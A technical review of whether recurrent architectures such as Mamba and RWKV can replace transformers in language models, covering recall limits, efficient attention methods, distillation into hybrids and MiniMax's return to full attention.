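In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 model and a transformer, each with about eight billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens with the same training settings. Most of the team were NVIDIA researchers, and Dao and Gu were co-authors from outside the company. Earlier controlled comparisons had used fewer than three billion parameters and one trillion tokens. On five common tests of everyday reasoning and school science, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6% and the transformer 68.1%.

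On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the gap depended on the length of training and the question format. After a shorter training run of 1.1 trillion tokens, with five solved questions in the prompt as examples, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 29.2%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were 50.1% and 48.7%. Waleffe and colleagues traced most of the early gap to the format, in which the prompt lists four answers and the model must reply with a letter. When they left out the list and measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer, the transformer scored 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2% after 1.1 trillion tokens. Mamba-2 apparently had the knowledge but needed more training to connect it to the right letter, which attention does easily.

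More training text did not help with the phone book task. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training passages, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the correct places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Naming the person before the phone book, so that the model had the name while reading the entries, improved the Mamba models' scores, but they still fell well before 4,096 tokens.

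### The newest models and the largest

The RWKV project's strongest claim to date is for RWKV-7, from March 2025. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a model with 2.9 billion parameters led its size class on multilingual tests and equalled the best English results, despite being trained on far less text than its competitors. The comparison is again with other people's models.

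Mamba-3 has a cleaner baseline because Lahoti and colleagues used the same procedure to train it, Mamba-2, a Gated DeltaNet model and a transformer. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The transformer averaged 55.4% on a set of standard tests, the basic Mamba-3 56.4%, and the version that writes four key–value pairs per token 57.6%. That version also had lower perplexity than the transformer, 10.24 against 10.51. These are small leads in small models, and NVIDIA's eight-billion-parameter models were trained on 35 times as much text.

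The same models did much worse at extracting facts from documents. On SWDE, which asks for particular details from web pages, the transformer scored 48.9% and the better Mamba-3 variant 36.3%. On a similar test with filings to the US Food and Drug Administration, the scores were 58.4% and 29.3%. Gated DeltaNet did no better than Mamba-3 on either test. The gap was usually a few points on questions about a passage, and the basic Mamba-3 was slightly ahead on one such test, DROP. Lahoti and colleagues, who include Mamba's inventors, concluded that laboratories would mostly use recurrent layers in hybrids. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of 100 and 230 million parameters. Its pure recurrent design lagged mainly on LAMBADA, where predicting a passage's last word depends on recalling the earlier text, and adding attention layers closed the gap.

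| Comparison | Pure model | Training text | Baseline | Level or ahead | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Mamba, up to 2.8 billion parameters | the Pile | Pythia, same text | perplexity | copying, phone book |
| OpenRouter | Eagle 7B (RWKV-5) | 1.1 trillion tokens | published models, other text | multilingual tests | English, against models with more text |
| Waleffe and colleagues | Mamba-2, 8.2 billion | 3.5 trillion tokens | transformer, same text and settings | everyday reasoning, school science | phone book; five-example MMLU by 1.4 points |
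| Peng and colleagues | RWKV-7, 2.9 billion | far less than its competitors | published models, other text | multilingual tests, English | not compared on equal text |
| Lahoti and colleagues | Mamba-3, 1.5 billion | 100 billion tokens | transformer, same procedure | perplexity, average of standard tests | extraction from documents |

None of these models is large by current standards. In 2023 the RWKV project trained a 14-billion-parameter version of RWKV-4, and no public pure model trained from scratch seems to be much larger. The project's official RWKV-7 release of August 2026, which it describes as attention-free, has 7.2 billion parameters. Featherless AI published a 72-billion-parameter attention-free model in 2025, but made it by replacing the attention layers of one of Alibaba's Qwen transformers, so most of its knowledge came from a transformer's training.

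The pure model trained with the most computation is probably Falcon Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model that an institute in Abu Dhabi trained on more than five trillion tokens in 2024. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a transformer from the same year with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, needed around 150 times as much. Leading laboratories have almost certainly used even more computation since, so the claim that pure models match transformers remains untested at the scale of those laboratories' main products.

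### How much a fixed state can hold

A recurrent layer with a fixed state must fail to copy a long enough text, and the proof is a matter of counting. After a recurrent model has read a text, its state determines everything it will write next. If the state can take $|S|$ different values, the model can write at most $|S|$ different copies. A text of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$ words can take $D^L$ forms. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that, for texts drawn at random, the probability of an imperfect copy satisfies

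$$\mathrm{err}>1-\frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A recurrent head with a 128 × 128 state stores 16,384 numbers, or 131,072 bits at 8 bits each. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits, so the head can hold at most 7,443 random tokens. For random texts just one token longer, it can copy at most about one in 18,000 without error.

Real text is easier to store because much of it is predictable. At a perplexity of 10, each token takes about 3.3 bits on average, so with ideal compression the same head could hold about 39,000 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues found signs of this effect when they had models copy passages from the web. Shuffling the words hurt Mamba more than the transformers, and the largest Mamba model failed on every shuffled string of 300 tokens.

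A whole network has far more memory than a single head. NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model has 56 layers with 128 heads each, and every head stores 8,192 numbers, for a total of about 59 million. At 8 bits each, these numbers could hold about 26 million random tokens from the model's vocabulary of 256,000. But the model began to fail on phone books of 500 tokens, so a shortage of bits cannot explain the failure.

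Part of the loss comes from how a recurrent layer stores things. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, examined what small Mamba models learn when they must read a list of pairs such as A6, B3, C7 and answer 3 when B appears again. The layer learns short codes for keys and values that are almost at right angles to each other, and stores their products as linear attention does. Reading a key therefore returns the right value plus a small residue from every other pair. These residues partly cancel, so for $n$ pairs in a state of $M$ numbers the noise has a typical size of about $\sqrt{n/M}$. The right value must also beat every other word in a vocabulary of $V$, and the largest of $V$ random errors is about $\sqrt{2\log V}$ times the typical one. Leaving constants aside, the layer therefore recalls reliably when

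$$M\gtrsim 2\,n\log V$$

so the state must grow in proportion to the number of facts and only slowly with the vocabulary. Koren and colleagues also proved that no recurrent design can do fundamentally better than this.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured the constants on the same kind of task for linear attention and DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without decay. A layer recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state with a vocabulary of 8,192, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. The state needed per pair thus rose by 12.5%, close to the 15% or so predicted by the rule of Koren and colleagues. At this rate, a head with 16,384 numbers holds about 500 pairs. If it were copying random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, it would hold about 550 tokens, while the counting bound at 8 bits per number would allow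 10,900. The usable capacity is about a twentieth of the theoretical one, but much more than standard training achieves.

### Why trained models recall so little

Transformers learn to copy strings more easily than Mamba does. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to repeat random strings of up to 300 letters, and Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples. They also trained both on strings of at most 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. As the strings got longer, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' fell gradually. A transformer with a modified way of encoding positions stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

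The transformer finds the previous place where the last few letters occurred and writes whatever came next there. Jelassi and colleagues confirmed this by planting repeated sequences in the text. Accuracy held when the repeats were four letters long and dropped at five or more, as expected if the lookup uses about five letters. A recurrent model cannot look back, so it must have stored the right letter before it reaches the search key. When the experimenters put the key before the text, Mamba needed to store only the key and the few letters after its match, and it worked perfectly on texts longer than any it had trained on.

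Perplexity hides this weakness because recall matters for few tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained several 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens and looked separately at tokens that completed a rare pair already seen in the same text, which made up 1.7% of all tokens. On these, the recurrent models' loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than the transformer's, while on all other tokens it was almost the same. A gap of 0.22 on 1.7% of tokens adds 0.004 to the average loss, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.04. This difference would be barely visible in a benchmark based on average prediction, but the weakness would matter to a user asking for an invoice number. When the first occurrence of a rare word was at least 512 tokens back and the same token preceded it both times, the gap was 0.52 to 0.85, so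 the recurrent models gave the correct token about 43 to 59% of the probability that the transformer did.

### Thinking aloud and multi-hop questions

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can let it solve problems that it can't solve in one go. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that this isn't enough for recurrent models when the task depends on looking something up in the prompt. Once a recurrent model has read the prompt, its state holds all the information it has kept, and everything it writes afterwards is computed from that state. If the state has fewer bits than the list it must search, writing more steps can't recover an entry that the state has lost.

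Some tasks need such lookups without appearing to. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is a tree (connected, with no loops). A model that reads the lines one by one must keep track of which points are already connected, which takes more memory as the graph grows. In their experiments with very small Mamba models, accuracy with chain of thought fell quickly as graphs grew from 16 to 64 points. Accuracy was almost perfect when the models could search the prompt while reasoning. Wen and colleagues also proved that adding either such a search function or a single transformer layer lets a recurrent model with chain of thought solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A pure recurrent model with a good search tool may therefore do well in practice, though it needs extra steps.

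Multi-hop questions need several lookups in sequence, where each result determines the next lookup, such as finding a book's author, then the author's birthplace, then that town's population. Most of the evidence that recurrent layers are bad at this comes from small experiments and theory, though there are also reports from developers such as MiniMax, a Chinese company that found a multi-hop deficit in its own large hybrids. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, studied a chain of $L$ lookups in tables that appear in the prompt in reverse order of use. A layer that reads from left to right therefore passes each table before the relevant row has been determined. A transformer with $L+1$ attention layers can solve this, but Ye and colleagues proved that a hybrid with $L-1$ attention layers can't, even with $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent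 layers after each of them. For two lookups, this means that one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers isn't enough.

The proof covers Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, but it applies only to prompts far longer than any used in practice. It assumes that the number of heads times their dimension times the bits per number is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. NVIDIA's eight-billion-parameter transformer had 32 heads of dimension 128, which at 16 bits per number gives 65,536. For two lookups the exponent is $1/1024$, so the prompt would need at least $65{,}536^{1024}$ tokens, a number with almost 5,000 digits. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say that its practical meaning needs testing. The hybrids their theorem covers also have too few attention layers for the task. The known solution for 14 lookups requires 15 attention layers, so the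 theorem gives little reason to doubt a hybrid that has 15.

### Where recurrent models do better

Recurrent layers have an advantage in state tracking, including on tasks harder than parity. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences of modular arithmetic, where results wrap around like the hours on a clock, and tested them on longer ones. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, Mamba-3 scored 98.5 on expressions without brackets and 87.8 on expressions with them, while Mamba-2 scored 47.8 and 0.9. A Gated DeltaNet variant that can flip the sign of a stored value did slightly better than Mamba-3 on both.

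Peng and colleagues proved that RWKV-7 can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. One example is tracking which of five shuffled cups hides a coin. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer can't do this for arbitrarily long shuffles in a single pass, because its number of layers is fixed and each does one round of parallel work. A recurrent layer can update its state once per move, as the task requires. Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which LSTMs tracked a variable that flips between values, while transformers failed on cases unlike their training data.

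The advantage is limited because a transformer can write down the position of the coin after each move and read it back. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with chain of thought can imitate a recurrent model with chain of thought using modestly more parameters, whereas a recurrent model can't imitate the transformer. A transformer can therefore make up for its weakness in state tracking by generating more tokens, but a recurrent model can't recover what it has dropped from its state unless it can read the prompt again. The recurrent model's weakness is more serious for a laboratory whose models already reason at length before answering.

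### Can training repair recall?

Lindqvist and Orvieto argue that much of the recall deficit comes from training. They trained a single DeltaNet layer, with the same state size as one layer of their language models, to recall pairs, and it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 from a text of about 16,000 tokens. After standard training, their full DeltaNet language model copied only 56% of the tokens in a 2,048-token passage, against 95% for the transformer. In this test, the model is given the correct previous tokens at each step, so it can predict about half the tokens without having seen the passage. With its state size unchanged, the DeltaNet model scored 99.8% on 4,096-token passages after fine-tuning on copying, and 98% on 16,384-token passages after further training.

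As a side effect, this fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy at predicting text it had not seen before from 49% to 22%. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore tried a gentler approach during the last fifth of ordinary training. They repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with a long context. Averaged over four recurrent designs, extraction from documents improved by 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2, while perplexity on two standard text collections rose by an average of 2.0. A Kimi Delta Attention model trained with both techniques throughout reached 48.9% on extraction, close to the 52.1% of a transformer with standard training.

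That comparison favours the recurrent model, since transformers also gain from recall training. The improvement is less reliable when the model has to write a complete answer. In a test of finding numbers and words hidden in long texts, the same Kimi-style model predicted 98% of answer tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens, but on a slightly broader set of tasks it wrote only 66% of complete answers correctly. The decay in some recurrent designs can also make copying harder to learn. After training on random copying, a plain linear-attention layer reproduced 91% of 4,096 tokens, while a Kimi Delta Attention layer with the same state size reproduced only 49%, because many of its channels kept decaying.

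### How much this explains

The deficits explain most of why laboratories have not adopted pure models, and lock-in need not play a large part. Users paste contracts, code and tables into these systems and expect exact names and numbers back. Pure models failed at this kind of task in 2023, in 2024 and again in Mamba-3. In NVIDIA's experiment, more training text removed most of the gap on MMLU but did not reduce the phone-book failure, although it should have helped on every test if recurrent models were simply under-tuned. A laboratory that wanted the efficiency of recurrence also did not have to wait for better training methods, since a few attention layers repair recall. NVIDIA's hybrid, with four attention layers out of 56, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests.

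This also gives a sensible reason why nobody has trained a pure model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The run would be very expensive, tests of small models had already shown where it would probably fail, and the best likely outcome was a model about as good as a hybrid. It is less clear whether the deficit is permanent. Lindqvist and Orvieto's recall training dates from 2026 and covers models of 340 million parameters, and the methods that laboratories use to train and test their models developed around transformers. Some of the gap may therefore come from those methods, and measuring how much would require a much larger pure model with recall training from the start. The weaknesses of pure models also don't explain why hybrids took more than a year to become common in large laboratories after NVIDIA had found, by June 2024, that they were better than both pure models and transformers.

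## How transformers became cheaper without being replaced

One reason hybrids spread slowly may be that transformers kept getting more efficient. The argument for recurrence was that transformers need a lot of compute and memory to process long texts. Since 2020, engineers have repeatedly reduced those requirements, mostly without giving up direct access to earlier tokens.

### Faster full attention and a smaller cache

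FlashAttention, which Tri Dao, Dan Fu and colleagues released in 2022, computes exactly the same output as ordinary attention while moving less data. A naive program writes the whole table of query–key scores to the processor's main memory and reads it back to apply the softmax. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the table for one head has 268 million entries, or about half a gigabyte at two bytes each. FlashAttention cuts the table into tiles that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, finishes one tile at a time and discards its scores.

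The final softmax weights depend on scores in every tile, so the program first normalises within each tile and corrects the result later. If tile $s$ has output $o_s$ and its exponentials add up to $Z_s$, the full output is

$$o=\sum_s\frac{Z_s}{\sum_r Z_r}\,o_s$$

If the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 are split so that 2 and 1 are in one tile and 0 is in another, the weights within the first tile are 0.73 and 0.27. That tile holds 91% of the total weight, so the corrected weights are 0.67 and 0.24, as before. Because FlashAttention gives the same result, laboratories could adopt it without retraining their models, but it still makes the same number of comparisons.

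Transformers usually shrink the KV cache with grouped-query attention (2023), in which groups of heads share keys and values. Noam Shazeer's multi-query attention (2019) went further, with all heads sharing one set. In Llama 3 70B, 64 query heads share eight sets. If each head had its own, the cache for a million tokens would be eight times as large, about 2.6 terabytes. Each query is still compared with every earlier key, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same, but decoding is faster because the chip moves less data.

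Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector $c$ and stores only that. A learned matrix $U$ would turn $c$ back into a key, but the layer can skip this step because

$$q\cdot(Uc)=(U^\top q)\cdot c$$

DeepSeek-V3's multi-head latent attention transforms the query once and compares it directly with the stored vectors. The model stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 gigabytes for a million tokens at two bytes per number. That is roughly a fifth of the cache Llama 3 70B needs, though DeepSeek-V3 is a much larger model.

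### Sliding windows and sink tokens

Sliding-window attention computes the usual softmax over only the last $w$ tokens. The work per token and the cache both stop growing once the text is longer than the window. Older information can still reach the current token indirectly, because each layer can pass it forward by up to one window. With 32 layers and a 60-token window, information can in theory travel about 1,900 tokens, though little of the detail is likely to survive so many steps.

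A transformer trained with full attention fails badly once its attention is limited to a window of recent tokens that no longer includes the start of the text. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one even when no token is relevant, and trained transformers learn to put the spare weight on the first few tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. Always keeping the first four tokens in the window with the recent ones prevents this failure and needs no further training.

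### Learned sparse attention

In learned sparse attention, a small scoring network called the indexer picks the earlier tokens that seem relevant to the current one, and ordinary softmax attention runs only on those. The cache keeps the exact key and value of every token, so the model can still retrieve an invoice number from far back if the indexer selects it. The method saves computation and memory traffic, as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, but the cache still grows.

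DeepSeek's version, from 2025, scores earlier tokens individually, and all the heads in a layer use the same selection. The indexer is small, but it still scores every query against every earlier token, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Qwen Team cut the number of scores to a quarter by averaging the indexer's keys over blocks of four tokens. For each query, the layer selects the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or 2,048 tokens, plus any recent tokens that do not yet fill a block. At a million tokens, the softmax covers about 0.2% of the text.

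Selecting the top blocks is an all-or-nothing step, so the usual gradients can't teach the indexer which blocks to choose. Qwen's team trained it to imitate full attention instead. If $p_b$ is the share of attention that block $b$ receives from the teacher and $\hat p_b$ is the indexer's estimate, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\sum_b p_b\log\frac{p_b}{\hat p_b}$$

which is zero when the two agree. After 1,000 steps on the indexer alone, the team trained the whole model with sparse attention for another 8,000. Its loss stayed within about 0.0001 of the full-attention version's. On eight standard benchmarks the sparse model averaged 76.8 and the full-attention model 75.9. On RULER, a set of tests that hide facts in long texts, it scored 93.0 against 90.1 for texts of more than 512,000 tokens. On another retrieval test it was about one point behind at 128,000 and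 256,000 tokens and ahead at greater lengths.

Qwen reports 7.6 times faster prefill and 4.9 times faster decoding at a million tokens, compared with dense grouped-query attention. These figures cover only the attention module. If attention took 90% of a model's prefill time, making it 7.6 times faster would make the whole prefill about 4.6 times faster.

MiniMax's design, described by Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, selects larger blocks of 128 tokens. It scores individual tokens, gives each block the score of its best token and keeps 16 blocks, again 2,048 tokens. Each group of query heads that shares keys and values makes its own selection, and the block containing the current token always counts as one of the 16. Large blocks suit graphics processors, which read contiguous stretches of memory quickly. For a text of $N$ tokens, the arithmetic for full and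 sparse attention is

$$F_{\text{full}}=2H_q d\,N^2,\qquad F_{\text{sparse}}=H_{kv}\,d_{\text{idx}}N^2+4H_q d\,N\cdot 2048$$

where $H_q$ is the number of query heads, $H_{kv}$ the number of key–value sets, $d$ the length of a key and $d_{\text{idx}}$ the length of the indexer's keys. The test model had 64 query heads, four key–value sets and keys of length 128. If the indexer's keys also have length 128, the ratio at $N=2^{20}$ (about a million) is 28.4, which matches the published saving. The indexer then accounts for 89% of the remaining work, and because its term also grows with $N^2$, the saving could never exceed 32 times, however long the text.

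The measured speedups at a million tokens were 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decoding, on an Nvidia H800 processor. Lai and colleagues trained two models with 109 billion parameters on three trillion tokens, one with full attention and one with sparse attention from the start. The models scored 67.0 and 67.2 on MMLU, respectively. They also switched a trained full-attention model to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. After further training on long texts, this version matched full attention on RULER at 128,000 tokens (72.1 against 72.0) but was 2.1 points behind on a group of document-retrieval tasks. Lai and colleagues list the remaining retrieval gap as future work.

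Those speedups do not apply to MiniMax-M3, the much larger model that the company released with this attention in 2026. It has about 428 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. In its launch post, MiniMax claims that at a million tokens, M3 has more than nine times faster prefill and more than 15 times faster decoding than its predecessor, M2, with a twentieth of the computation per token. M2 had about 230 billion parameters and used full attention in all 62 layers, according to VentureBeat, after MiniMax had tested sliding windows and rejected them. Because the launch figures compare two models of different sizes, they don't show how much of the gain came from sparse attention.

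### Converting a trained transformer

Laboratories can also fit recurrent layers into an existing transformer. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher). The main attraction is that this costs less than training a hybrid from scratch, which Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call "prohibitively expensive" in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*.

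*Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that starts with a copy of the transformer and replaces its attention layers with recurrent layers, which start with the same query, key and value matrices. For the first 100 million tokens, each new layer trains to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced, while the feed-forward parts stay fixed. For the next 600 million, the whole model trains to match the original transformer's next-token probabilities by minimising KL divergence. The total of 700 million tokens is one five-thousandth of the 3.5 trillion that NVIDIA used to train its Mamba-2 model from scratch.

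Li and colleagues varied how many attention layers the student kept. Everyday-reasoning scores hardly changed, and a student with one attention layer came close to the teacher. But scores on RULER rose steadily with each layer kept. Qwen2.5-7B, used as the teacher, scored 94%. Its student scored 86% with a quarter of the attention layers and 91% with a third. The loss was much larger for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, where keeping a quarter of the layers lowered the score from 87% to 54%.

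The choice of layers also matters, and there are about 94 million ways to keep nine layers out of 36. Li and colleagues converted every layer, restored one attention layer at a time, and kept those that brought the student closest to the teacher. Lan, Zheng and colleagues objected that this treats layers as independent, when two layers may do the same job. They gave each layer an adjustable mixture of its attention and recurrent versions, tuned all the mixtures jointly, with a penalty for using attention, and kept attention where the mixture still relied on it. In a follow-up, *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), Lan, Wang and colleagues tested complete hybrids and let their weights adapt during the search. Selection took 0.72 to 3.57 hours of processor time for models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

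### A window against converted models

Developers have converted many transformers into purely recurrent models, including a 72-billion-parameter one from Featherless AI. They usually judged these models by how much of the original transformer's benchmark scores they kept, but seldom compared them with the easiest way of capping a transformer's memory use. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues at Microsoft made that comparison in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (2026). With no training, they restricted each token in the original transformers to a 64-token window made up of the first four tokens and the 60 most recent. For attention heads of dimension 128, the cache for this window is no larger than a recurrent state.

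Averaged over 11 transformers, the window kept 93.2% of the original MMLU score. Twelve conversion methods kept 36.9% to 92.4% after training on 20 million to 100 billion tokens. Averaged over six tests, the window kept 99.0% and the best converted family, an RWKV-6 design, kept 99.1%.

The lowest of these percentages, 36.9%, corresponds to a score of 24.2% on a test with four answer choices, which is no better than guessing. Subtracting the 25% that guessing gives also lowers the window's result. On Llama 3 8B it scored 59.8% against the original's 65.5%, which is 91% of the original's score but only 86% of its margin over chance. The window's results for QwQ-32B are identical to the original's on all six tests, which looks like a copying error. Without that model, the window's average falls to about 92.5%, level with the best converted family. However, the averages cover different sets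 of transformers. On the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, the window scored 81.8% on MMLU and the RWKV-6 conversion 77.5%, against the original's 84.6%.

The 64-token window did very badly when the model had to write out a solution. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored between 0 and 2.7% on five models whose original scores ranged from 50.8% to 82.1%, probably because the question leaves the window while the model is still working on the answer. A 512-token window scored between 41.7% and 58.8%, ahead of the converted models but usually far behind full attention. Converted models did better on programming problems, where an RWKV-7 conversion of Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.1% and no window scored above 40.2%. On RULER, every method with fixed memory failed. With Qwen2.5-7B, full attention scored 98.6%, the 512-token window 22.7% and the RWKV-7 conversion 10.9%.

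Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues left out hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, which are the models that large laboratories use. Their result is therefore evidence against using little compute to convert a transformer into a model without full attention, but we can learn little from it about recurrent layers trained from the start. Qwen's team trained two hybrids in which one layer in four used full attention. The hybrid whose other layers were recurrent beat the one whose other layers used a 128-token attention window on seven of nine benchmarks.

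The comparison also weakens some of the evidence for near-parity. If a transformer can keep most of its MMLU score while attending to almost nothing beyond 64 tokens, the score mainly reflects what the model learned in training, so an equal score from a recurrent model is weak evidence about its memory. Li and colleagues found that, after distillation, a window of 16 tokens was enough for everyday-reasoning tests. The tests in the previous section on which pure models matched transformers were largely of these kinds.

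### Did the threat speed up the improvement?

In 1967 W. H. Ward coined the term "sailing ship effect" for the idea that an established technology improves faster when a new one threatens it. He claimed that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after steamships appeared than in the previous 300. Sandro Mendonça re-examined the shipping case in 2013 and disputed that steam was the cause. Attention also became much more efficient while recurrent designs were approaching it in quality, which raises the same question of whether competition caused the improvement.

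| Year | Recurrent layers | Cheaper attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | multi-query attention |
| 2020 | linear attention | sliding windows for long documents |
| 2021 | S4 | |
| 2022 | | FlashAttention |
| 2023 | RWKV-4, Mamba | grouped-query attention |
| 2024 | Mamba-2, parallel training for the delta rule | latent attention |
| 2025 | RWKV-7, Kimi Delta Attention | DeepSeek's sparse attention |
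| 2026 | Mamba-3 | Qwen's and MiniMax's sparse attention |

The dates give little support to the idea that competition from recurrent models prompted these savings. Multi-query attention came a year before linear attention, and grouped-query attention came out in May 2023, seven months before Mamba. FlashAttention did follow S4, but its inventors were hardly defending the transformer against recurrence, since Christopher Ré worked on both and Dao went on to co-invent Mamba. Latent and sparse attention came after Mamba, as the idea would predict, but demand for models that could process long texts was growing at the same time and would have been a reason to save computation anyway. Lai and colleagues justify their design by the needs of agents that read hundreds of thousands of tokens. They mention recurrent layers as one of several ways to save computation, and kept the softmax so they could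 reuse existing software and hardware.

Whatever caused these improvements, they reduced what a laboratory could gain by switching to recurrent layers. To decode a token after a million others, a full-attention head with vectors of length 128 needs about 268 million multiplications. MiniMax's design needs about 8.9 million, counting each head's share of the indexer, and a recurrent Gated DeltaNet head needs 65,536. The recurrent layer's advantage in arithmetic thus fell from about 4,100 times to about 140 times. Its advantage in memory is still larger. At that length, even DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache takes up about 400 times as much memory as the states of 80 recurrent layers. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses recurrent layers in three of every four positions and sparse attention in the fourth, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also combines the two.

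## What it costs and risks to switch

The work and risk of switching matter more when a laboratory has less to gain from a new architecture. It must write new software, retune its training and find out whether the new model is worse at something its tests miss. MiniMax, which built two very large hybrids and then returned to full attention, has described these problems in unusual detail.

### MiniMax-01 and M1

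*MiniMax-01* (January 2025) presented MiniMax's first large hybrid, MiniMax-Text-01. The model has 456 billion parameters, with 45.9 billion active for each token, and 80 token-mixing layers. One layer in eight uses softmax attention. The others use lightning attention, a form of linear attention that runs in chunks, much as Mamba-2 does.

MiniMax gave formulas for the training arithmetic of a model without experts. If the work that does not depend on the length of the text counts as 1, then for $n$ tokens and token vectors of $d$ numbers the total is approximately

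$$F_{\text{full}}=1+\frac{n}{6d},\qquad F_{\text{hybrid}}=1+\frac{n}{48d}$$

With $d=6{,}144$, as in MiniMax-Text-01, the hybrid saves about 16% of the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens, 74% at 196,608 and 84% at a million.

MiniMax's engineers first tried the design on models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Purely recurrent models matched full attention on most tests but did badly at finding a single fact planted in a long text, and the hybrids did not have this weakness. The engineers also estimated how the average loss $L$ falls as the computing budget $C$ rises:

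$$L_{\text{full}}=3.7087\,C^{-0.0798},\qquad L_{\text{hybrid}}=3.4797\,C^{-0.0763}$$

The hybrid's loss is lower, but the full-attention curve falls slightly faster, so the hybrid's lead shrinks from 6.2% at $C=1$ to 4.7% at $C=100$. The difference between the exponents is small and may be noise, but it gives no reason to expect the hybrid's lead to grow in a larger model.

MiniMax then trained two mixture-of-experts models with 28 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The hybrid scored 49.5 on MMLU and the full-attention model 49.3. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, the hybrid scored 32.2 and the full-attention model 28.2. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they scored 6.8 and 4.6. The hybrid was slightly behind on school mathematics and on a Chinese exam benchmark. The company built the full-size model based on these results.

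*MiniMax-M1* (2025) followed in June. MiniMax trained the same network on another 7.5 trillion tokens and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. To write 100,000 tokens, M1 needed about a quarter as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1, a full-attention model. On a test that asks for one of several similar items in a text of 128,000 tokens, M1 scored 73.4, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (76.8) and well above OpenAI's o3 (56.5). M1 was behind the latest version of DeepSeek-R1 at the time in mathematics and programming competitions. MiniMax (2025) was still promoting the hybrid design at a technical seminar in July.

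### The return to full attention

In late October 2025, MiniMax went back to full attention with M2. Haohai Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* During development of MiniMax-Text-01, hybrids looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench, the benchmarks everyone was using. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning. The engineers designed a cheaper substitute test to measure this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun did not know whether the substitute would still predict real performance at an even larger scale: "We haven't run those experiments yet."

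MiniMax has not published scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders cannot judge its size or cause. The theoretical result by Ye and colleagues on chains of lookups probably does not explain the deficit. MiniMax-Text-01 has ten softmax layers, and the known solution needs at most ten for nine lookups. The model may have had too few attention layers to learn such chains reliably, or its training may have caused the problem.

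Lock-in doesn't explain MiniMax's decision well either. By October 2025 the company had already written the software for hybrids and trained two of them, so it was giving up an investment in recurrence. The remaining reasons were the quality it had measured and its fear of weaknesses that its tests had not detected.

### The M2 comparison

MiniMax did publish scores for a different hybrid. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the engineers took a model with full attention, restricted part of its attention to a sliding window, and continued pre-training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. They varied the share of full attention, mixed full and sliding-window attention within layers as well as between them, and added sink tokens. Some of the scores follow.

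| Stage | Test | Task | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | MMLU | exam questions | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Pre-training | MATH | competition mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Pre-training | RULER CWE, 32,000 tokens | most frequent words in a long list | 99.0 | 99.0 |
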